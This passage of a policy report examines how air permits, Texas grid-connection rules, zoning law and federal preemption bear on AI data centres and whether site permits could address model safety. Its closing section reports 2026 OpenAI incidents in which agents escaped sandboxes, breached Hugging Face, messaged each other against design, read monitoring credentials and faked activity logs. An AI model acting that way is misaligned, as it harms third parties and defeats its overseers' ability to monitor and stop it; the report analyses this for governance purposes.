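The same rule sets easier requirements for temporary turbines, which are small and medium turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. Their NOx limit is 25 ppm when they burn natural gas, and the operator mostly has to keep the manufacturer's certificate and proof of a test within the past five years. EPA does not let an operator gain more time by replacing one temporary turbine with another, and moving a turbine around the site does not restart the 24-month period. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary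 status for the whole period, so its owner may have been violating the stricter standard from the first day.

Lawyers have read the rule in opposite ways. The Southern Environmental Law Center took it as confirmation that large turbines need permits. Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026) stressed how much it reduces data-centre operators' obligations. Both are partly right. EPA kept portable turbines under the stationary standards but included an exclusion that will take effect if it adopts nonroad standards for them. By September 2026 EPA was considering such a change, according to an environmental lawyer interviewed by Axios. If EPA goes ahead, xAI's argument could become law for future sites.

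EPA has also proposed letting companies build the shells and some foundations of buildings before they have an air permit. The National Law Review's *What’s New in New Source Review* (2026) notes that this would help data-centre developers start earlier.

### What xAI trained there

Colossus was built to train Grok, xAI's family of AI models and the chatbot based on them. Epoch AI estimates that training took a little under $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for Grok 3 and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ for Grok 4, roughly five times the $10^{26}$ threshold. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, more than four months before any turbine at the site had a permit. Even if the air permit had contained a safety condition, that condition would have come too late to apply to Grok 3's release.

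On 8 July 2025, six days after the county issued the permit, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. xAI released Grok 4 the next day without publishing a report on its safety tests, and researchers at competing developers criticised the company for it. The NAACP and its partner filed an appeal against the permit on 16 July over turbines and NOx.

In January 2026, after people used Grok to produce sexualised images of women and children, the UK regulator Ofcom began investigating X under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission did the same under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI. These authorities could act against the company or the platform, but none had any say over the power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The state board unanimously approved the plant's 41 turbines in March.

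Only the Justice Department made AI itself an issue in the turbine dispute, and it did so in xAI's favour. It argued that the air pollution lawsuit should end because federal agencies, including the Pentagon, rely on AI tools. Mississippi Today reports that Grok has helped launch missiles in the conflict with Iran. A safety regulator might instead treat such a use as a reason to scrutinise the model more closely.

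The permit does not depend on the tenant either. Anthropic now uses Colossus 1, and its models and safety practices differ from xAI's, but this does not change how much NOx the turbines may emit.

### The bills on environmental reporting

Two matching bills in Congress would require large AI data centres to report their environmental effects every year. Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 9183 with Nanette Barragán on 8 June 2026, and Senator Edward Markey introduced S. 4727 the next day. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) covers a facility, or a group of connected facilities, that runs equipment for AI training or inference and has a capacity or peak load above 50 MW. Both Colossus sites are well above this threshold. EPA would have to decide whether a "connected" site includes a power plant a mile away in another state, like the one in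 Southaven.

| Subject | In the operator's annual report? |
|---|---|
| Electricity use, energy sources, on-site and backup generation | Yes |
| Power usage effectiveness, performance per watt, carbon intensity per task | Yes |
| Water use | Yes |
| Local air and water pollution, noise and light | Yes |
| Electronic waste | Yes |
| Other effects of AI use | If EPA asks for them |
| Names of the models and the customers | Not listed |
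| Number and type of chips | Not listed |
| Compute used for each training run | Not listed |
| Results of safety tests | Not listed |

The item on "other positive and negative impacts" is open-ended, but it appears in a list of environmental effects, so a court would probably not let EPA use it to demand tests for dangerous capabilities. A separate one-time study would cover the environmental effects of model choice and data centre leasing, but it would not require operators to name their tenants in the annual reports.

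An operator that failed to report would first be asked to correct this. After six months without a report, EPA could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay, though the bills set no amount. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). The new bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a House with a Democratic majority.

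The reports could still be used to estimate how many operations the chips carried out in a year, by multiplying their performance per watt by the year's electricity use. For a 100 MW site full of H100s, the estimate would be about $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, enough for nine runs at the $10^{26}$ threshold. It would not separate training from inference, and operators could ask EPA to withhold the underlying numbers as confidential business information.

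## Grid connection rules in Texas

xAI burned gas in Memphis because the local utility could not supply enough electricity in time. A company that wants to run a training site on grid power has to apply for a connection and wait for it. Texas is a useful place to follow such an application, because a 2025 law sets out the procedure for very large customers and more than 1,800 projects had joined the queue by August 2026.

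The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid in most of the state. Local utilities own the lines and deal with customers, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas makes the rules. Senate Bill 6 of 2025 required the commission to write connection standards for large loads, those whose demand exceeds a set number of megawatts. Lawmakers wanted to attract business and keep the grid reliable, but also worried about "stranded" infrastructure. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that ordinary customers would pay for lines built for a data centre that never opens.

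### From the request to the agreement

The standards apply to customers who request a new or larger connection for a site with a total load above 75 MW. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* allows the commission to set a lower threshold but not a higher one. If the 75 MW covers the whole site, including cooling, it can power about 37,000 to 43,000 H100s. With NVIDIA's Rubin chips, 75 MW is enough to finish a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in about 24 days at 16-bit precision. A company could therefore train a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a site too small for the Texas standards to apply.

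The customer must first apply to the local utility, prove that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest, and pay for a screening study of the transmission lines. The law sets the minimum fee at $100,000. The commission's draft rule of March 2026 kept that fee for projects of 75 to 250 MW and raised it to $300,000 for larger ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. Under the draft, the customer also pays any study costs above the fee.

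To help the utility judge how serious the request is, the customer must disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer may omit or anonymise commercially sensitive details, and the utility may share the information only with the commission and ERCOT. The customer must also describe any backup generators that can cover at least half of the site's demand. The draft rule required details of their fuel, limits on running hours and time to reach full output.

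ERCOT used to study connection requests one at a time. Texas RE's *Large Load Development* reports that the number of requests made this unworkable for grid planners and developers. In June 2026 the commission approved a new process in which ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more in batches. The first batch study, called Batch Zero, is supposed to show how much power the grid can supply to each project in it.

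Most large loads had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to take part, or $50 million for a 1,000 MW site, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The customer can get some or all of the security back once it has met its milestones for increasing demand and operated for a set period. A customer that withdraws can also get some back, but under the draft rules it would recover only 20 percent of what was left after paying the utility's costs.

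The draft also contained a non-refundable fee of another $50,000 per megawatt. In September 2026, the commission dropped this fee from the final rule and gave projects more time to reach their milestones (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Dropping the fee saves the 1,000 MW site $50 million.

After the study, the customer signs a connection agreement. The March draft gave the customer 30 days to sign before losing its place. On 5 November 2026 the commission's staff published a proposed standard contract, which is open for comment until 14 December. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes its main terms. The customer would pay the full cost of its connection, report its water and energy use, and accept audits by ERCOT and the commission's staff. Its minimum bill would depend on the peak demand in the contract, so it would pay for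 capacity even if it didn't use it. In some circumstances ERCOT could give unused capacity to someone else.

The staff also asked whether the contract should bar a customer from assigning it to another company. This would make it harder for a site to change hands without the commission noticing. In many cases it would not reveal which AI developer uses the site, because a developer that rents computing capacity from the owner does not need to sign the grid agreement.

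### Cutting the supply in an emergency

Senate Bill 6 provides three ways to reduce a large site's demand when the grid is short of power.

| Measure | When ERCOT can use it | Sites affected | Effect on a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup order | In an emergency, after nearly all of ERCOT's market services are in use | Large loads with backup for at least half their demand | Can continue on the site's own generators |
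| Load shedding | When utilities have to cut customers off to keep the grid stable | Most sites on transmission-voltage lines that connected after 2025 | Slows or stops unless the site has other power |
| Paid reduction | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Sites of 75 MW or more that have sold this service | Slows or stops as the company agreed in advance |

An order to use backup generators does not allow a site to exceed its emission limits, so an air permit can restrict how long the generators run. The utility and ERCOT must plan ahead for load shedding, and any equipment they need to reduce the site's demand must be in place before the site connects.

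Sastry and colleagues argued for governing AI through hardware partly because chips can be unplugged, and Texas now requires something close to that ability. But a power cut only interrupts a training run. Developers regularly save copies of the model during training, so they can resume from the latest copy when the power returns or move it to another site.

In July 2026 the commission also approved "ride-through" rules, which require large computing sites to stay on the grid and keep operating through brief disturbances in voltage or frequency. If many sites switch to backup power at the same moment, the sudden drop in demand can make a small disturbance worse. A commission staff member quoted in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) wrote that the danger grows with each large computing site that connects.

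The industry objected to the cost. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* cites an industry representative, Goostree, who estimated it at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, 10 to 20 times the security for Batch Zero. Data centres and other large industrial users also argued that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers. If a court agreed, ERCOT could struggle to enforce even a voltage rule.

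### Governor Abbott's pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit all data centres seeking a connection, and to approve no more connections until they had finished. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power.

Abbott's directive was broader than the 75 MW rule. According to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), it covered every data centre in ERCOT's queue regardless of size, and did not distinguish between AI, cloud storage and cryptocurrency. The directive probably does not apply in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, according to the same article, which adds that it may also not apply to sites that generate all their own power and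 don't connect through ERCOT.

Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what Abbott wanted to know about each project:

- its financing, including government money and tax incentives
- its expected power use and any on-site power plants
- its water use and cooling
- its plans to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbours
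- its owners and "controlling interests"

Abbott wrote that his top priority was Texans' "safety and quality of life", by which he meant matters such as affordable energy, a reliable grid and water. His list does not include chips, tenants or the models that companies will train.

ERCOT turned the list into a survey of more than 250 questions. By early December, 95 percent of the projects in the audit had answered, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT also asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates, but the developers of only six were open to it. ERCOT thinks concern about exact locations explains part of the reluctance, so it will publish each project's county instead of its coordinates. It plans to release the answers of willing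 companies in January 2027 and will not name the others.

In September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits for data centres. The state's environmental agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community effects. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

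Some reports described this as the end of the whole freeze, but as of 28 November, National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT or the commission had lifted the pause on grid connections. ERCOT must report by 10 December on which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero and on the community effects. The commissioners plan to discuss the findings on 17 December.

Even if they lift the pause then, it could soon return. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until the legislature passes stricter rules. Texas legislators have already proposed ending data centres' tax breaks and publishing the centres' agreements with cities.

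### Why the queue overstates demand

When Abbott announced the pause, customers were asking ERCOT for more than 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90 percent of it for data centres. The requests totalled more than five times Texas's record hourly demand, which was 91 GW on 22 July 2026 (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

Companies will not build most of the capacity in the connection queue. A developer that has not settled on a site can apply in several places and keep the application that succeeds first, but each application adds the project's full demand to the queue. Some applicants may also lack a tenant or the money to build. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

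The law's duty to disclose similar requests helps ERCOT identify duplicates, and its security requirement makes it expensive to hold a place without a real project. At $50,000 per megawatt, security for all 474 GW would come to $23.7 billion.

ERCOT's provisional sorting in September gives a better idea of what might get built. National Law Review reports these figures:

| ERCOT's category | Projects | Requested capacity | Share of capacity in the table |
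|---|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier) | 204 | 66.4 GW | 13% |
| Studied load (second tier) | 158 | 127.9 GW | 26% |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 61% |

The categories add up to 735 projects and 496.5 GW. Both totals differ from those reported in August, so the table can't show what share of the original 474 GW is real. ERCOT placed only 66.4 GW of the requested capacity in its top tier, but that is still nearly three quarters of the state's record demand.

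A safety regulator that treated each grid connection request as a future training cluster would count some clusters several times and plan for many that no one will build.

### What ERCOT knows and what it can act on

Once a large data centre has completed the full procedure, Texas officials know its peak demand from the agreement, its location from the proof of site control, and the timing of its demand growth from the milestones. The audit identifies its owners and anyone else with a controlling interest. A safety regulator would not need a new inspection system to collect this information, although the law keeps customer-specific details confidential and exempts them from public records requests.

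ERCOT and the commission can also exclude a project from a study if it does not provide security, limit its power if the lines cannot carry it, and cut its supply when the grid runs short. Abbott said they must deny a connection to any project that does not comply with the audit.

None of these powers depends on how safe an AI model is. The Texas Legislature directed the commission to support business development, limit stranded costs and maintain reliability. If tests showed that a developer's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, the site would still use the same amount of electricity, and its neighbours would be no more likely to lose power. The commission would have difficulty finding support in the law for refusing the connection on this ground.

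A model that is good at hacking is a harder case, because it could be used to attack the grid's control systems. The commission could argue that this makes it a reliability issue. But refusing to connect one site in Texas would do little to protect ERCOT, since a model trained in Ohio could be used to attack the Texas grid just as well. The argument would better support rules on how all operators protect their control systems.

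In July 2026 the commission and ERCOT asked the legislature for more authority, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026). They want clearer power to set reliability requirements for data centres and a state register of the centres' water and electricity operations. They also want to extend the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act to large data centres, so that foreign actors cannot use them to threaten the grid. This extension comes closest to a security review of AI hardware, but it concerns foreign control of a site and the danger to the power supply, so it would not address a Texas-owned company training a dangerous model.

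### The federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states, so ERCOT's grid, which lies almost entirely within Texas, is largely outside its authority. On 18 June 2026, the day Texas approved its batch process, FERC ordered six regional grid operators that serve other parts of the country to each justify their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones.

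According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), FERC used its orders to seek clearer applications and studies, and protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades. It also wanted rules for data centres next to power plants, coordinated studies of the power plants that serve them, and flexible service for customers willing to reduce their use on request. All six grid operators have now filed proposals. They use similar tools, such as size thresholds and deposits, but differ on costs, on when a customer must reduce its use, and on whether it must bring its own power supply.

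FERC chose this regional approach over a single national rule and left siting, retail service and retail rates to the states. PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and the East Coast, expects a power shortage from 2027 and wanted new large users to secure extra power or accept being the first to lose supply in an emergency. FERC rejected that part of PJM's plan in October because states, not FERC, decide which customers to cut off, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

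PJM's Large Load Registry started on 12 October, and utilities must now report customers that use large amounts of electricity at one site. PJM can't order these customers off the grid ahead of others, whereas Texas has written special emergency rules for such customers into state law. A federal safety agency that wanted to enforce its rules through the grid would have to deal with this division of authority in every region.

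The White House and Congress have focused on the cost of electricity. In the voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, large technology companies promised to pay for the power and grid upgrades that their data centres need. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3, but opponents blocked it in the Senate. On 9 November, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Both bills, like those on environmental reporting, will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first.

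### Sites that generate their own power

A company can keep a promise to pay for its power by building its own power plant. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" generation because the electricity reaches the data centre without passing through the utility's meter. Abbott's pause made this option more attractive. Mondaq advised developers who need power quickly to consider ways to start without ERCOT, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas generators as a remaining workaround.

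A site that never connects to the grid does not go through ERCOT's procedure. It files no connection request, posts no financial security and has no equipment through which a utility could cut its supply, so ERCOT would have neither a contract stating the site's peak demand nor a way to turn it off. The site probably still needs an air permit for its turbines, and researchers can still see it on satellite images.

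Many sites will combine grid power with their own generation, which makes their grid files hard to interpret. Colossus began with 50 MW from the utility and needed more than three times as much. Senate Bill 6 can be read as either including or excluding such a site from the Texas standards. One passage defines a large load customer by the size of the connection it requests, and 50 MW would be too small. Another applies the standards when the "total load at a single site" exceeds the threshold, and Colossus would have been well above it. An agency that wanted to find training clusters would need the second reading, because the first leaves out the power a site generates itself.

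Texas has stricter rules for a data centre that takes power from an existing plant, because that electricity would no longer be available to everyone else. Owners of most plants that were operating independently on 1 September 2025 must notify ERCOT before supplying a new large load directly. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effect on the grid, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or set conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. The implementing rule, published by the Texas Secretary of State, keeps the same time limits.

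The commission can require the data centre to reduce its demand during certain events, or the power plant to keep capacity available for the grid. It imposed such conditions in July 2026, when it approved an AI data centre next to a wind farm. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, reported that the site must cut its demand quickly in a grid emergency and faces limits on joining programmes that pay customers to use less power.

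The order is a rare example of a regulator setting operating conditions for a particular AI site. An AI safety agency cannot be a party to the case, because only the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies in the arrangement can be. The conditions must also be necessary for reliability.

If lawmakers attached safety conditions to grid connections, developers would have another reason to generate their own power, on top of the deposits, the ride-through costs and the pause. The largest developers can most easily afford this, and they are also the most likely to train frontier models. To cover them, a safety rule would have to apply to the chips or the training itself, wherever the electricity comes from.

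## Why permits do not consider the models to be trained

Officials in Loudoun County, Memphis and Texas examined noise, exhaust and power demand in detail but did not ask what models developers would train. The most obvious reason is that the law probably would not let them act on the answer. But legislatures could change the law, so the practical reasons matter too.

### The limits of zoning and utility law

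Courts distrust zoning conditions that depend on who uses the land. In *Dexter v. Town Board of Gates* (1975), a New York town had rezoned land for a shopping centre on the condition that only the supermarket company Wegmans could benefit. The state's highest court held the condition invalid because zoning regulates the use of land, not the person who owns or occupies it. By the same reasoning, a county could not approve a data centre for Anthropic and refuse an identical one for SpaceXAI.

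Whether a county may consider the type of model is a harder question than whether it may consider the developer's name. A county could argue that training a dangerous model is a use of land, like storing explosives, which zoning boards restrict to certain places. But explosives endanger the people next door, and the matters that Virginia's zoning statute lists, such as transport and property values, also concern the area around a site. A county that refused a data centre because of its models would have to persuade a judge that they create a problem for that area.

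Utilities have a comparable duty to treat similar customers alike. Texarkana charged customers outside the city limits more for water and sewer service. In *City of Texarkana v. Wiggins* (1952), the Texas Supreme Court held that a utility may not treat customers in similar situations differently without a good reason, such as a higher cost of serving them. Texas can set special rules for sites above 75 MW because they affect the grid differently than a shop does. Two 300 MW data centres with the same pattern of demand are similar customers, even if one trains a model that is good at hacking.

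The commissions that regulate utilities also have limited mandates. The NAACP asked the Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, to ban racial discrimination in hiring by the companies it regulated, since the law told the commission to act in the "public interest". In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that this phrase takes its meaning from the statute's purpose, which was mainly to secure plentiful energy at reasonable prices. The commission could consider discrimination only where it affected customers' rates. Although federal law already prohibited job discrimination, the commission could not enforce that policy through its general power over energy companies. An energy regulator that wanted to consider the dangers of AI models would have an even weaker case.

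A county or commission that acted on its own would therefore probably lose in court. Its case would be much stronger if the legislature had widened its mandate, as Texas did for large loads in 2025.

### Approving a building before its models exist

Years can pass between the approval of a site and the first training run there. Quantum Park's dispute with Loudoun County depends on zoning approvals from 1998, when nobody could have tested a model that a company might train on the land in 2028. Even xAI, which built Colossus in months, had no finished Grok 3 to test when the project began.

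Officials cannot test a model before approving the building because it is trained only afterward, but they can attach permit conditions that apply for as long as the building operates. The Memphis air permit, for instance, requires monthly emissions records. A permit could similarly require the operator to report each large training run before it starts.

A data centre may also have mixed uses, since a cloud company may rent one building to many customers, each of whom can switch between training and inference at any time. Even federal rules written for AI sites do not separate the two. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order from July 2025, defines a data-centre project as one that needs more than 100 MW of new load for inference, training, simulation or the generation of synthetic data.

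A permit condition binds the permit holder, who may not know what its tenants are running. The holder could write a reporting duty into its leases, but someone would still have to check the reports against the computers' records. County inspectors have neither the access nor the training to do that.

### Expertise, secrecy and the location of harm

Planning staff can assess a noise study but not whether a test of a model's hacking ability was hard enough. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that even states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with AI risks to national security. *Key Considerations for Policymaking on Data Centers*, the AI Now Institute's guide for campaigners and officials, lists the regulation of AI technology among the powers of states. For local governments it lists only narrower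 subjects, such as procurement and their own use of AI.

Counties approve many things that they cannot assess themselves. Fairfax County has builders submit noise studies, and EPA accepts a manufacturer's certificate for some turbines. If a competent national body issued a certificate for a developer's safety tests, a county could accept it in the same way. The county would be able to check the certificate but would add little judgment of its own.

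Secrecy is easier to deal with. Permit files are often public, and a file that described a cluster's security or a model's most dangerous abilities could help criminals. But testers can examine a model by giving it tasks, so a county would never need a copy of the weights. Texas already keeps customer-specific details of grid applications out of public records, and a legislature could protect safety reports too.

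A more fundamental obstacle is that a model can cause harm far from where it is trained. A generator's noise affects the people nearby, but people anywhere can use a model or suffer from its misuse. A county that rejected a site on safety grounds would lose the tax revenue, while any benefit would be spread over everyone else. There might be no benefit at all, because the developer could build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute warns that a local moratorium could encourage construction just across the county line, but adds that strong rules may embolden neighbours to adopt their own.

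Air pollution also crosses borders, and local agencies enforce national standards against it through their permits. Local agencies can therefore use permits to enforce a rule about distant harm, but only after a national authority has written it. Congress has not yet agreed on such a rule for AI models.

### Executive Order 14365

States could give their counties and utility commissions the missing authority, but the Trump administration has tried to limit what states do about AI. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation. It also directed them to leave some subjects to the states, including AI compute and data-centre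 infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms.

The order thus treats sites and models as separate subjects. A state law that made a data-centre permit depend on model tests would concern both, and the order does not specify how to classify such a law. The exemption limits only what the president's advisers may propose, so it does not bind Congress, and it gives counties no new powers.

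Only a federal statute, or a valid regulation made under one, can displace state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding restrictions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and a ban on certain federal broadband funds for states with "onerous" ones. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that state AI laws are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt them.

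Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, applies to developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The bill's original text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

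One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a different version on 19 November that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Democrats will control both chambers from January.

The choice between these versions matters for permits, as the regulation of nuclear power shows. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the US Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. California's stated reason was economic, since the waste problem could make the plants unpredictably expensive. The Court said that the state could not have blocked them out of concern for radiation safety, which was for the federal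 government to regulate. If Congress copied that arrangement for AI, a state could refuse a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills, but not because of the safety of the models trained there. Under Trahan's version, a state would have a better chance of defending a safety condition.

The regulation of sites was separate from the regulation of models long before Executive Order 14365 was issued in December 2025. So far, the order has made states more cautious about linking the two.

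### The argument over joining the two

Some people think the separation is right because a regulator should judge a model by its abilities and behaviour, which an inspection of the building cannot reveal. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI safety, he made a related argument that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That criticism applies even more to rules aimed at the largest buildings.

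The industry also wants uniform rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, told a panel in December 2026 that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA puts the federal savings from preemption at about $600 billion through 2035, but that estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. The worry about differing rules is reasonable even without the estimate. If fifty state laws are hard to follow, rules on models in thousands of counties would be much harder, and residents who object to a site over noise or power bills could use a safety condition to delay it.

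Those who want to link permits to models answer that a model can do harm while a company is still training or testing it, before any rule on releases applies. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to use their own best models before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They want the law to give governments information about these unreleased models, but they would impose the duties on developers and don't ask for site permits.

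Extending that argument to the building requires believing that the site offers something the developer cannot be relied on to provide, such as an independent record of what is running or an independent way to stop it. Sastry and colleagues' observation that a frontier run uses thousands of chips, usually in one place, supports that belief. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal charter system that would go further. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems running on it, but not both, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

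Much of the disagreement is about whether developers notice trouble, report it and stop in time. If they do, a law that binds developers is probably enough. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide some evidence on this question.

### OpenAI's incidents in July and September 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Two models took part in the breach, and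 the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

The behaviour had started earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run in which OpenAI meant them to work separately. OpenAI's investigators later found that serious cases of such communication had become more frequent as a training run continued.

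On 20 September an agent in another training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes confusion about whether it should have been stopped. OpenAI had tightened its security after July, but Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the upgrades were not enough.

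| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | Observed agents' messages and forbidden internet access, but those who led the July response did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool and on-call staff | Decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team, after an outage | Removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server, after which evaluations resumed |
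| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Stopped the intrusion and disclosed it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring and investigators | Began stopping evaluations and made the connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring and a human reviewer | Stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert |

No zoning board, environmental agency or utility appears in these accounts. It is hard to see how one could have helped detect the intrusion, because an agent attacking another company uses about as much electricity as one doing its assigned task. Hugging Face, which had no role in the test, found the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

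The incidents support the claim that harm can begin before release. OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so a rule that applied only at release would never have covered it. A rule for training sites alone would also be too narrow. The break-in happened during an evaluation, which is a form of inference, so a permit condition triggered by training would not have applied, even though the behavior behind the break-in developed in training.

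The evidence on stopping a run is more mixed. OpenAI could stop its own jobs on both occasions. In June its staff chose to continue, and in September they hesitated, so a power switch at the site would have helped only if someone with better information had controlled it. However, the July agents also gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and Axios reports that they could read the credentials of the company's monitoring tool. According to Mission Local, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The best reason in either incident for involving the site is that records and shutdown controls would be harder for agents to reach if the site's owner kept them outside the developer's network.

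A regulator could also inspect a cluster's network connections without knowing anything about the model, much as an inspector checks a laboratory's ventilation. In both incidents, a path to the internet caused the trouble. But OpenAI's own engineers overlooked those paths, the second time just after a security overhaul, so an outside inspector might overlook them too.

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. It decided for itself when to resume. It did so on 1 October and told the public on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified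 this.

California's SB 53, which has applied to the largest developers since January 2026, may not have required OpenAI to report the July incident. Three of its four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

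According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the exception for evaluations covered OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena doubt this because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. Their reading follows the wording more closely, but they still think it is unclear whether the incident meets the rest of the definition.

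OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would close much of the gap without regulating the data center itself. OpenAI opposed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

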